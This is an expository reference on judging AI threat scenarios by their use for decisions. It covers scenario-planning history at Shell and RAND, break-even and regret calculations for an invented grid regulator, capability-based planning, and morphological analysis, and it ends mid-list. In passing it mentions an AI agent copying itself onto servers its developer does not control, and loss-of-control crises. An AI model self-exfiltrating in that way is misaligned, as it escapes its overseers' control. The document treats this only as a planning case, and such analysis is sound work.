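# What makes an AI threat scenario useful for decisions rather than merely compelling

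## What an AI threat scenario is and the five tests applied to it

An AI threat scenario is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm from artificial intelligence could come about, starting from the present. The harm may begin with an AI system, such as an agent that copies itself onto servers its developer does not control, or with people who use AI to do damage they previously could not. Governments, AI companies and research groups write these scenarios to help decide what to fund, forbid, build or rehearse. Probably the best known is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Being famous or frightening does not make a scenario useful, since some gripping scenarios have no effect on what a ministry or company decides to do, and some dull ones do.

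The word "scenario" came from film. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the American research organisation RAND, adopted it after Hollywood had moved on to "screenplay", and reportedly liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) recount this history in *Defining scenario* and then try to establish what planners now mean by the word. They searched the planning literature for sentences containing "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", found 405, kept the 77 that were real definitions, and counted the words in them. This produced a fairly stable composite definition, in which a scenario is a plausible, internally consistent story about a possible future that is shaped largely by forces outside the planner's control, and is one of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Threat scenarios often depart from this definition because they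 are presented without alternatives.

In computer security, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat scenario* as a set of separate threat events, with one or more sources, "partially ordered in time". The definition at the head of this section has a stronger requirement than order in time, because each event must help cause the next.

### Forecasts, risk registers and fiction

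A *forecast* states how likely an event is by a given date, such as "a 20 per cent chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a European capital before 2030". A scenario describes how that blackout could come about and doesn't need to include a probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, excludes likelihood from its scope.

Planners usually need both forecasts and scenarios. A decision-maker who hears a forecast of "20 per cent" learns little about whether any particular action would change the figure, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. A scenario lays out a chain of causes, so it at least shows where an action might have an effect. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance organisation,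 observes that a strategy tends to succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone then has to estimate which scenarios are more likely. Planners can therefore also use scenarios to find out which forecasts are worth commissioning.

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists what could go wrong, typically with a score for likelihood, a score for severity and the name of whoever is responsible. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) sets out the common definition of risk behind these scores, which is predicted probability multiplied by predicted consequence. An entry might read "AI-enabled cyberattack, likelihood 3, impact 5". This is a sensible way to rank many risks, though an entry's ranking is only as good as the probability used. The entry also leaves out the path to the harm, so a reader can't tell what would happen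 first or where a defender could step in.

Fiction is harder to distinguish from a threat scenario. Spaniol and Rowland concede that scenarios are "necessarily fiction", since the events have not happened. But the author of a threat scenario must give causes that would operate in the real world, while a novelist may use a coincidence because it makes a better chapter. A reader who shows that one step could not happen has therefore damaged the whole scenario, though the same flaw would not ruin a novel.

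### What scenarios are for

Scenarios are most commonly used to test an existing policy. Officials suppose that the scenario has come true and work out how the policy would fare. The Government Office for Science calls this stress-testing and lists early warning among the other uses of its scenarios. For early warning, analysts work backwards from the harm to the events that would have to precede it, and watch for those events.

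A scenario can also expose a missing capability. Suppose that at step four someone must shut down an AI agent running on rented servers in three countries. Walking through the step may reveal that no agency has the legal power to order the shutdown, or the staff to carry it out. Defence planners routinely work this way. Sarma and colleagues note that these planners develop responses to a contingency without waiting to agree on its probability.

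Scenarios also persuade people. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, calls narratives "unmatched" at making people feel that the future could differ from the present. An author can succeed at this and fail at everything else, so it makes sense to ask early on what a scenario is for.

### Three older practices

Other fields have been writing and testing scenarios for much longer than AI researchers have, and each began doing so in response to a particular kind of mistake.

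Intelligence analysts worry about forming a view early and then reading each new report as support for it, a problem they call a mind-set. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* traces this problem to incomplete and ambiguous information, the complexity of world events and the limits of the human mind. It recommends *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures for laying out and checking one's reasoning, such as listing rival explanations and marking which evidence counts against each. A RAND review found that US agencies strongly promoted these techniques but made little effort to assess whether they improved analysis.

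In a *war-game*, people take roles and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. Because the opponent is a person trying to win, the game guards against plans that succeed only because the planner decided what everyone else would do. Armies have used war-games since the early nineteenth century. A tabletop exercise is a simple form in which participants talk through a crisis.

Corporate scenario planning grew out of Kahn's work, and the oil company Shell did much to shape its current form. In the most common version, a group builds a few contrasting futures through discussion, without computer simulation, and then examines its strategy against each. The method is meant to keep companies from committing to a single forecast, usually an extension of current trends, that leaves them without a plan if it is wrong.

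### Deep uncertainty, and planning for what will not happen

Best guesses do the most harm under *deep uncertainty*, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or how the system works. The standard definition, from Lempert and colleagues in 2003, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Under ordinary risk, the probabilities are well understood. For example, an insurer can predict quite well how many houses will burn this year, though not which ones.

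Advanced AI fits the description. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed for deployment explains some of that gap, but changes in framing alone could move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. By early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power pointed to the 2030s. Argument doesn't settle the matter either. Convergence Analysis describes an exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and skilled generalist forecasters debate the risk of extinction from AI. After months, neither group had moved much towards the other's view.

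Under these conditions, a detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen as written. Lempert and colleagues write that any small number of stories about the future "is bound to be wrong".

A scenario can be useful even when its exact story is very unlikely, because it stands for a family of similar futures and preparing for one often helps with the others. A fire drill may assume a fire in the third-floor kitchen, but the alarm, unlocked exits and roll-call will still work if a fire starts somewhere else. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, likewise notes that each scenario may be improbable and still prompt early contingency planning. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that planners who prepare for a severe case often end up with tools that also work in milder ones.

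The argument applies only to preparations that would also help in other scenarios. A measure that helps only if events unfold in the predicted order, with the predicted adversary, is no more likely to be needed than the scenario is to occur. The argument can also justify too much preparation if nobody counts the costs. Sarma and colleagues warn that a sufficiently terrible possibility can be used to defend almost any amount of precaution.

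Planners look instead for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably well across many different futures. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know if it would save taxpayers money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost them money, but both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. Two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would end up covering. In the model, the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of both. Members could disagree about the odds of an attack and still see which option did well across that range, and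 Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND may give its own analysis too much credit, but it reversed the official estimate without needing a better prediction of terrorism.

RAND had a model that converted assumptions into dollar amounts. For many AI harms, no one has a model that the parties would accept, so planners use a handful of written scenarios, and the quality of each one matters more.

### The five tests

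*Internal coherence* means the parts of a scenario do not contradict one another or known facts. If a company keeps its new model secret in March and millions of customers depend on it in April, the author has to explain what happened in between.

A scenario has *causal specificity* when its author explains, for each step, what causes the next one and what could stop it. Names, dates and dialogue do not count, because a story can be full of them and still jump from "the model is very capable" to "the model controls the grid" without explaining how.

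A scenario has *decision-relevance* if taking it seriously could change which option a named decision-maker should choose. The decision-maker must be named because a scenario that matters to a hospital may be of no use to a central bank.

The test of *falsifiable signposts* is whether a scenario includes observable events, each with a date, whose occurrence or absence should change belief in the scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own, which would qualify as a signpost if it had a date. To apply the test, a reader can ask what we should have seen by when, and what we will conclude if we have not seen it.

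*Emotional impact* is how strongly the scenario makes readers feel fear, urgency or hope. The test is whether that feeling is in proportion to the size and likelihood of the harm, and whether readers can act on it.

An author should aim as high on the first four tests as time and length allow, because removing a contradiction or adding a checkable date doesn't make a scenario worse. But each additional event the story requires makes the whole sequence less likely, so causal specificity should come from explaining the necessary steps rather than adding more.

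A scenario can have too much emotional impact as well as too little. A sound scenario with too little goes unread, and officials find it hard to prepare for something they cannot picture. When there is too much, readers start to treat the vivid picture as evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe how this can skew AI policy. The harms of being unprepared are vivid and easy to blame on someone, while the harms of premature regulation, such as research that nobody pursued, are diffuse and slow to appear, so they receive too little weight. Strong feeling is useful when it draws attention to a danger that would also matter on a calm reading, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

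Suppose the managers of a regional water supplier read a story in which a hidden superintelligence seizes the world's infrastructure in a single night. The story may be terrifying and even coherent, but it gives them no reason to prefer one water plan to another, because every plan they are considering does equally badly in it. It would matter to an official who could stop a company from training such a system.

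Lempert and colleagues also describe an undramatic scenario that RAND brought to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan did not account for climate change. Across 200 sets of assumptions, the plan ran at least 20 per cent over its expected cost in about 120. These overruns came when three things happened together: precipitation fell by a tenth or more, the amount soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change harmed imported water supplies more than expected. The agency expanded its recycling and its storage of surplus water for dry years, and committed to comparing supply with demand every five years and adjusting the plan if the gap grew too wide. With these changes, the number of high-cost cases fell to 25, and the plan won support even among ratepayers who doubted that the climate was changing.

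## Starting from the decision the scenario must inform

The water agency in Southern California had to decide whether to keep its existing plan or change it, so RAND's analysts knew what their 200 sets of assumptions were for. An author who starts with an alarming AI capability and looks for a reader afterwards has no decision to guide the scenario. It helps to write down who will decide, which options they have, when they must choose, and what would change their mind before writing the story.

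The decision should be defined narrowly, starting with a specific person who has the authority to make it, such as the head of an electricity regulator who can sign a budget, rather than "policymakers" in general. The options should be things this person could do, usually including doing nothing. The date matters because evidence that arrives in September cannot help a minister who had to choose in March. The hardest part is identifying what would change the decision-maker's mind. If they can't name any finding that would move them to another option, a scenario may still help train their staff, but it will not inform the choice.

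### How Shell's planners came to start from managers' assumptions

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, learned to begin with the decision-maker after his early scenarios failed. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell had planned since 1965 with a computerised system called the Unified Planning Machinery. The system covered six years and was based on the assumption of "more of the same", but Shell's longer-range studies suggested that the oil market would soon switch from favouring buyers to favouring sellers.

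Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company. He took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them into four futures. These led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. In 1971 Shell's planners produced four global scenarios. One assumed that existing trends would continue, another that oil-producing governments would triple the tax they took, a third that growth would be low, and a fourth that demand would move towards coal and nuclear power. The set was internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not use it. Wack sums up the usual reaction as "So what! What do I do with scenarios?"

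These managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil. But they could judge a drilling site using theories and comparisons from geology, and the scenarios gave them nothing similar.

Wack's team then studied what each oil-exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink later in the decade, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. The planners sorted the exporters by their reserves and their ability to spend the income, and found no country with plenty of both. So no exporter had both the oil and the motive to pump as much as Shell's expansion plans required.

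In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, a supply disruption occurred around 1975. The second assumed, as most managers did, that there would be enough oil, and spelled out what would have to happen for that to be true. The planners called one of the scenarios in this second family the "three-miracles" scenario. It required large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their only asset, and years without a war, an accident or a surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to cover one.

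Top managers took notice of the scenarios, but Wack reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. He concluded that a scenario has no effect unless it changes the picture of the world that managers act on.

For the 1973 version, written before the oil embargo began that October, the planners worked out what the disruption would mean for each part of the business. They told the exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions. They told the refining and marketing managers that theirs would become a low-growth industry, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for building too much. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the crisis by five years, roughly the time needed to bring a new plant into service, and by fifteen years, roughly the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use these to estimate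 how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come.

Wack later wrote that whenever managers left a scenario unused, it was because the planners had not designed it around those managers' deepest concerns. In his second 1985 article, he recalls telling a well-known futurist that the man's six scenarios were beautifully written and "impenetrable".

Shell had to relearn this lesson after top managers largely ignored its scenarios of the 1980s, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history based on interviews with almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. Some interviewees blamed planners for not listening to executives, and others blamed scenarios that had too many global themes and too little about energy or Shell. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, responded with long structured interviews about executives' worries,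 hopes and uncertainties. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 such interviews, each lasting three or four hours. The planners also found that managers offered three scenarios tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 they normally wrote two.

A scenario can start from managers' concerns without confirming what they think. Wack compared the task to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to go in front of the fish but within its reach.

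### What historians dispute about Shell's success

Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with financial gains "running into the billions of dollars", from selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them. That figure depends on what managers would have done without the scenarios, which nobody can observe.

Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, disputes parts of the story in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He reports that even the highest-priced scenario in the January 1973 planning book, "Energy Crisis", had oil rising only to $6.15 a barrel. Before joining Shell, he had guessed $10 to $12, which he considers about right. He also dates "the Rapids", Wack's name for the 1973 scenarios, to a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo began.

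Historians disagree about how much the scenarios affected Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that business journalists and publishers created much of Wack's reputation, and questions whether the scenarios directly improved strategy or profits. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, welcomes this skepticism but replies that Wack's own papers show his forecasts influenced Shell. He also traces the forecasts' effect on the British government, which Shell's planners had warned about the coming crisis.

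*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), by the historian Jenny Andersson, argues that Shell used its scenarios partly to convince its own managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. A planner who sets out to change how a decision-maker sees the world may also have an interest in what the decision-maker comes to believe instead.

Influential scenarios can also lead to bad decisions. According to Jefferson, an early scenario that favoured coal and nuclear power led to Shell's costly purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's half in 1981.

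Shell's early failures are better documented than its later success. Wack admitted them, although he had good reason to make his method look good. Turnbull finds that the June 1971 presentation made little impression on Wack's colleagues, and Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say the first scenarios were neglected because a small group of planners had involved too few top leaders. The redesigned scenarios are much harder to credit with what happened next, because the embargo would have got managers' attention anyway. Wack himself says that the events of October convinced anyone who still had doubts. Shell's history therefore supports the advice to start from the decision, but it is weak evidence that scenarios make money.

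### A regulator with £40 million to spend

The rest of this reference uses one invented example. An electricity regulator must decide, before it settles this year's budget, whether to pay £40 million to keep the grid operable by hand, with manual controls and staff trained to use them. The threat is that people use AI to break into the grid's control systems and black out a large area, which would cost the country £2 billion. Manual operation would halve that loss because engineers could restore supply sooner.

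Its advisers disagree about the likelihood of an attack during the period that the money covers. One puts it at 10 per cent and another at 40 per cent. They could argue about this for months, but the regulator can first work out how likely an attack has to be for the measure to be worth buying. This is the *break-even probability*, the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent if the attack came:

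break-even probability = 40 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 0.04, or 4 per cent

The measure costs £40 million. It prevents an expected loss of £100 million if the probability is 10 per cent, and £400 million if it is 40 per cent. Both advisers should therefore recommend paying, and more research into which figure is closer to the truth would not change the decision. An adviser who put the probability at 2 per cent should recommend against paying, because the measure would then prevent an expected loss of only £20 million.

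The same arithmetic helps show what would change the regulator's mind. Suppose that engineers doubt whether manual operation would halve the loss. If it prevented only a tenth of the £2 billion, the break-even probability would rise to 20 per cent, and the two advisers would disagree about what to do. Their dispute affects the decision whenever the measure prevents between 5 and 20 per cent of the loss. The regulator would learn more from a trial of manual operation than from another forecast, and a scenario written for the regulator should give most space to what happens in the control rooms after the attack.

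The threshold also depends on which options are considered. Suppose someone proposes a store of spare control equipment that costs £10 million and prevents £800 million of the loss. Choosing manual operation instead would cost an extra £30 million and prevent an extra £200 million, so it is worthwhile only if the attack is more than 15 per cent likely. The first adviser should now favour the spares and the second should favour manual operation. The 4 per cent threshold applies only when the alternative is doing nothing, and an author who left out the cheaper option would have hidden the only choice that depends on the forecast.

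This calculation counts only money and weighs every pound of expected loss equally. A regulator could reasonably pay at a lower probability if it especially fears a very large loss, or if manual operation would also help after storms or equipment failures.

### Choosing when nobody agrees on a probability

Sometimes the advisers cannot agree even on a range, or they dispute the size of the loss and how well each measure would work. *Robust decision making*, a procedure that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is meant for these cases. Analysts usually run it on a computer over thousands of combinations of assumptions, as RAND did for terrorism insurance, but the steps are the same for five combinations.

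The analysts first write down the options, the uncertain quantities, the measure of success and a model that connects them. For the regulator, the measure is expected cost, which is the money it spends plus the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss the attack would still cause.

They then calculate how well each option does in each future, without judging which future is most likely. One common measure is *regret*, the gap between an option's cost and that of the best option in the same future. If an attack is 10 per cent likely, doing nothing has an expected cost of £200 million, the spares £130 million and manual operation £140 million. The regrets are therefore £70 million, zero and £10 million. The table gives the regrets in five futures, in millions of pounds.

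| Future | Do nothing | Spares (£10m) | Manual operation (£40m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1% likely | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Attack 10% likely | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Attack 40% likely | 360 | 50 | 0 |
| Attack 40% likely, and the spares prevent only a tenth of the loss | 360 | 290 | 0 |
| Attack 10% likely, and staff shortages mean manual operation prevents only a tenth of the loss | 70 | 0 | 90 |

Manual operation is the best option in only two of the five futures, but it is the most robust when judged by largest regret, which is £90 million for manual operation, £290 million for the spares and £360 million for doing nothing.

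Next, the analysts look for what an option's bad results have in common. Manual operation does worst when the trained staff are missing. This step, near the end of the work, produces the scenario. The scenario describes the conditions under which the favoured plan fails, so it bears on the decision as soon as it is written.

The analysts use that weakness to improve the option and run the comparison again. If another £5 million paid for regular drills, and the drills kept enough staff ready, the largest regret would fall from £90 million to £35 million. It would now arise in the first future, where an attack is only 1 per cent likely and the regulator would have mostly wasted its money. Once the analysts have explained the remaining weakness, the officials have to decide whether to accept it.

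The procedure still requires some judgement about likelihood, because someone chose the five futures and a more unusual set could have favoured another option. Keeping the largest regret small is also a cautious rule, because one extreme future can determine the choice however unlikely it is. A regulator confident that the chance of an attack is at most 1 per cent should still do nothing.

### Planning for many threats at once

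A government faces many AI threats at once, and for most of them it has no model that could fill in such a table. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) reports a pilot of a coarser method. Defence planners have long used capability-based planning, in which officials work out which abilities they would need across many different scenarios, without ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

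The team worked with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each class they chose three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. The axes for cyberattacks were whether someone intends the harm, whether a few actors or many have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the critical step. The team looked for scenarios to cover every combination, and when several fitted the same one, they preferred the more severe. One scenario per combination would make 32 across the four classes, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

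They sampled this way because a carelessly chosen set of scenarios distorts whatever is derived from it. The United States once derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism.

A capability in the pilot is an action paired with a target, such as containing an AI system that a company has already deployed. The raters asked three yes-or-no questions, called gates, about each capability in each scenario. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government put it in place in time without having prepared? Would the response fail without it? They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales. Five decision rules turned these ratings into priorities.

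| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario needs it, it is at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It has the top score for effectiveness, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
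| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The researchers rated 13 of their 65 capabilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before its members agree how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems led with 32 per cent.

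The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it first appears. Four of the five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective, so they share much of their definition, and the ranking changed under the one rule that set a higher bar. Coordination seems to help a little in most crises but rarely to end one. A government that funded only the capabilities that consistently ranked highest could be well organised and still have no means of stopping the system causing the damage.

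In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. This result bears more directly on spending, because a government with 11 of them might be little better off than one with none. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities. Governments could also improvise more of what they needed in biological and cyber crises, because existing institutions already do part of the work.

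Mengesha and colleagues say that their specific ranking is tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves, rating each capability at most twice, and the ratings are informed guesses where no state has ever acted. Giving every scenario equal weight isn't neutral either, because the kinds of scenario that appear more often in the collection then count for more. The method also doesn't include triggers, so a government using it would know which capabilities to hold but not when to pay for them.

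### Whether scenarios change what people choose

All of this assumes that people choose differently when they are given scenarios. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested this with an experiment. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing several objectives under great uncertainty. Each participant used a decision tool that encouraged them to explore many varied options. One version of the tool presented the future through scenarios and the other through forecasts.

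The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants with scenarios picked robust strategies significantly more often. The researchers attribute this largely to the extra attention these participants paid to the worst futures.

Since the two groups explored similarly, the scenario group is unlikely to have simply come across better options. But the participants were advising on an exercise and had no fishery of their own to lose. A robust choice also isn't always the right one, because attention to bad futures can lead people to choose more protection than the risk justifies, as the regulator would if an attack were only 1 per cent likely. And the experiment compared a range of scenarios with forecasts, so it is weak evidence for relying on a single alarming story.

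Evidence from real organisations is thinner. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that senior transport experts strongly favoured building large freight projects at once, but moved to flexible approaches, such as building in stages, after working through four scenarios. They also describe a chemical company that tested its Asia-Pacific supply-chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. They report no comparison group in either case, so the experts might have changed their minds after any long discussion, and the company might have dropped its weaker projects anyway.

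Planners at an American city's water utility wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand, but most operational managers did not know what to do with them. Ten years later, when someone proposed another round, few people wanted to take part. Art Kleiner writes in his 2003 profile of Wack for the magazine *strategy+business* that most companies struggle to make effective decisions from the scenarios they create. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, calls the evidence mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision. Scenarios can change choices, at least in an experiment, but there is little sign that they do so reliably when nobody has connected them to a choice.

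### Threats that nobody has asked about

One danger of starting from a decision is that people ask about the threats they already know, so a planner who writes only what a decision-maker requests may miss the one that matters. In 1971, Shell's managers were planning refineries and tankers, and none of those plans would have led them to ask whether Iran might prefer to sell less oil. More recently, influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, the country's preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

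The usual reply is to separate searching for threats from using scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend starting with broad scenarios that cover a longer period and a wider field than the organisation normally plans for, then refining them for particular decisions. They add that the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they suggest that the set needs revision. Even Shell, an experienced user of scenarios, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

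A broad search still has to end with somebody's decision. If it turns up a threat that no one has asked about, the planner must find out who could act on it and how. If no one has the authority to act, the decision belongs to whoever could grant it. The electricity regulator might set aside a few days a year for scenarios unrelated to the £40 million, and have a named official turn any serious one into a new set of options with a date for deciding.

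This reply only partly answers the objection, because the people who run a broad search also have blind spots. Sampling along declared axes at least lets outsiders see what a team considered and point out what is missing. But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of threat classes and axes limits what they can find, and that a different team would have drawn different boundaries.

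## Checking that the story fits together and that each step causes the next

Mengesha and colleagues crossed three axes with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. An author can also use this kind of grid to find combinations that contradict themselves, a test of internal coherence called *morphological analysis*. It makes sense to do this before looking at causes, because a scenario that contradicts itself can be ruled out without working out how it would come about.

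### How morphological analysis works

The author lists the uncertain factors and the possible values of each, then compares the values two at a time. If two values cannot coexist, the author strikes out every combination that contains both. The remaining combinations are candidate scenarios.

For the electricity regulator, the factors might be these:

- Capable AI models are open to anyone, or only to vetted users.
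- The grid's regions share control software, or each region runs its own.
- A single flaw would open several regions to an attacker, or only one.
- The utilities watch their control networks closely, or they do not.
- Enough staff can run the grid by hand, or too few can.

Five factors with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Suppose the author decides that a single flaw cannot open several regions if each region runs its own software. This impossible pair fixes two factors and leaves three free, so it removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and 24 remain. A second impossible pair, involving two other factors, would remove only six more, because the first pair would already have removed two of its eight combinations.

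With so few factors, comparing pairs doesn't save any work. There are 40 pairs of values, more than the number of combinations, although a pair is easier to judge than a whole future. Comparing pairs saves work when the list is longer, since nine two-valued factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs.

Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three values. Suppose that no copy of a model ever leaves its developer's servers, that the developer blocks every harmful request, and that an attacker uses the model to plan a break-in. Any two of these could be true together, since an attacker might slip a request past the developer's filters or steal a copy and run it without filters. The three cannot all be true, so someone still has to read each surviving combination as a whole.

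### How the UK government got from 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science used a version of this method for its first AI scenarios, which it wrote quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. According to its report *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team consulted more than 70 experts and began with 27 uncertainties. It grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The team then described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

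The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the team used the vote to choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to write up in full.

The check removed 19 combinations, and the vote removed another eight that had passed it, so a future missing from the published set isn't necessarily incoherent. The office also deliberately left out largely benign futures, and any new UK government policy, since officials were going to test policies against the scenarios.

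The office itself called its two-ended axes "unrealistically binary". Some of them also combined separate factors. At one end of the axis for use, people used AI widely and felt positive about it, and at the other they used it less and felt negative, so the axis left out a future in which businesses use AI everywhere and the public resents it. The office restored some complexity when it wrote the narratives, and in one finished scenario firms automate widely despite a strong public backlash. But combining two factors into one still excludes some futures before anyone compares pairs, and a list of rejected pairs won't include them.

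For its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the general method but revised the factors. It made job losses a separate factor from AI use, increasing the number of factors from five to six, and moved constraints such as shortages of data and computing power from the ownership factor to the capability factor. It also replaced the two-ended axes with scales from 1 to 5. The ends of these scales are relative to the present, so a score of 1 for adoption still means that many people use AI.

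The finer scales allow more realistic futures, but they make the method harder to apply. Six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and ruling out one impossible pair of values removes only 625 of them. The choice of five scenarios therefore depends much more on expert judgement than it did with 32 combinations.

### Plausible futures that the check can remove

Most pairs are judged impossible because of beliefs about how the world works rather than logical contradictions, and some of those beliefs are wrong. In the grid example, the author struck out the futures in which regions run different software and one flaw gives attackers access to several of them. An engineer might reply that different programs often rely on the same component, or that one contractor may have remote access to all of them. If the engineer is right, the author has discarded eight futures that could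 happen, including some that the regulator most needed to see.

The combination of high capability and low adoption is easy to leave out in the same way. The Government Office for Science says its 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, because it will be more reliable and people will trust it. It acknowledges that use might not rise with capability if access is heavily restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of its five scenarios describes this future. If each factor in a scenario grid has two possible values, an author who rules out this pair removes a quarter of all the combinations.

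A future with low AI adoption could matter a great deal to the regulator. A utility with slow procurement rules and cautious lawyers may take years to adopt AI for its defences. A criminal group has neither, so adoption could be low across the economy but high among attackers. The reason for the low adoption also matters, because tight restrictions on access would hold back some attackers.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, published a fuller record of its choices for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). It cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers. One pair of answers it ruled out was a state-backed AI race between the United States and China without AI that can greatly speed up AI research. CFG considered this unrealistic because governments would probably not make AI such a high security priority without the accelerating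 gains from automated research. This judgement removes 128 combinations, but it is open to question, because a government might start a race if it expects AI to automate research, well before any system can do so.

CFG left out other combinations for reasons unrelated to coherence. It dropped futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said these futures were not unlikely, but were less relevant to policymakers. This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but someone who read only the finished scenarios might think that open models always lead to disaster.

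Loose definitions can also make a pair of conditions look impossible. CFG ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. CFG's list of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, which conflicts with an American front-runner. But CFG's explanation for ruling out the pair describes the same lead as at least a year, and a single American company could then satisfy both conditions.

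Outside reviewers can catch some of these mistakes. CFG first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Its reviewers suggested that the two countries might instead settle into a long rivalry, and CFG published both endings.

An author can make such corrections easier by listing every rejected pair with the reason for rejecting it: contradiction, implausibility or lack of relevance. Only contradictory pairs should stay out permanently. For an implausible pair, the author can ask someone who disagrees with the rejection to write a short account in which both values hold, and restore the pair if the account is convincing. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews a less strict technique, cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely various events are and how they affect one another's likelihood. Unlikely pairs then stay on the list with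 a low probability. However, experts must supply many more numbers, often with little evidence.

### What each step should contain

A coherent combination describes where the world ends up but doesn't show that it could get there from here. The author needs a chain of causes to show that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) traces this chain from a *hazard*, the source of the risk, through possible intervening events to a harm.

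Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that public AI scenarios rarely trace the full path from hazard to harm, and that most public risk estimates only measure what models can do. They point out that a capability is a source of risk and only one input to an estimate of harm. If a model scores well on a hacking test, we still don't know who would use it, against which target, or what would happen after the break-in.

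To make a chain easy to check, the author can write down five things for each step:

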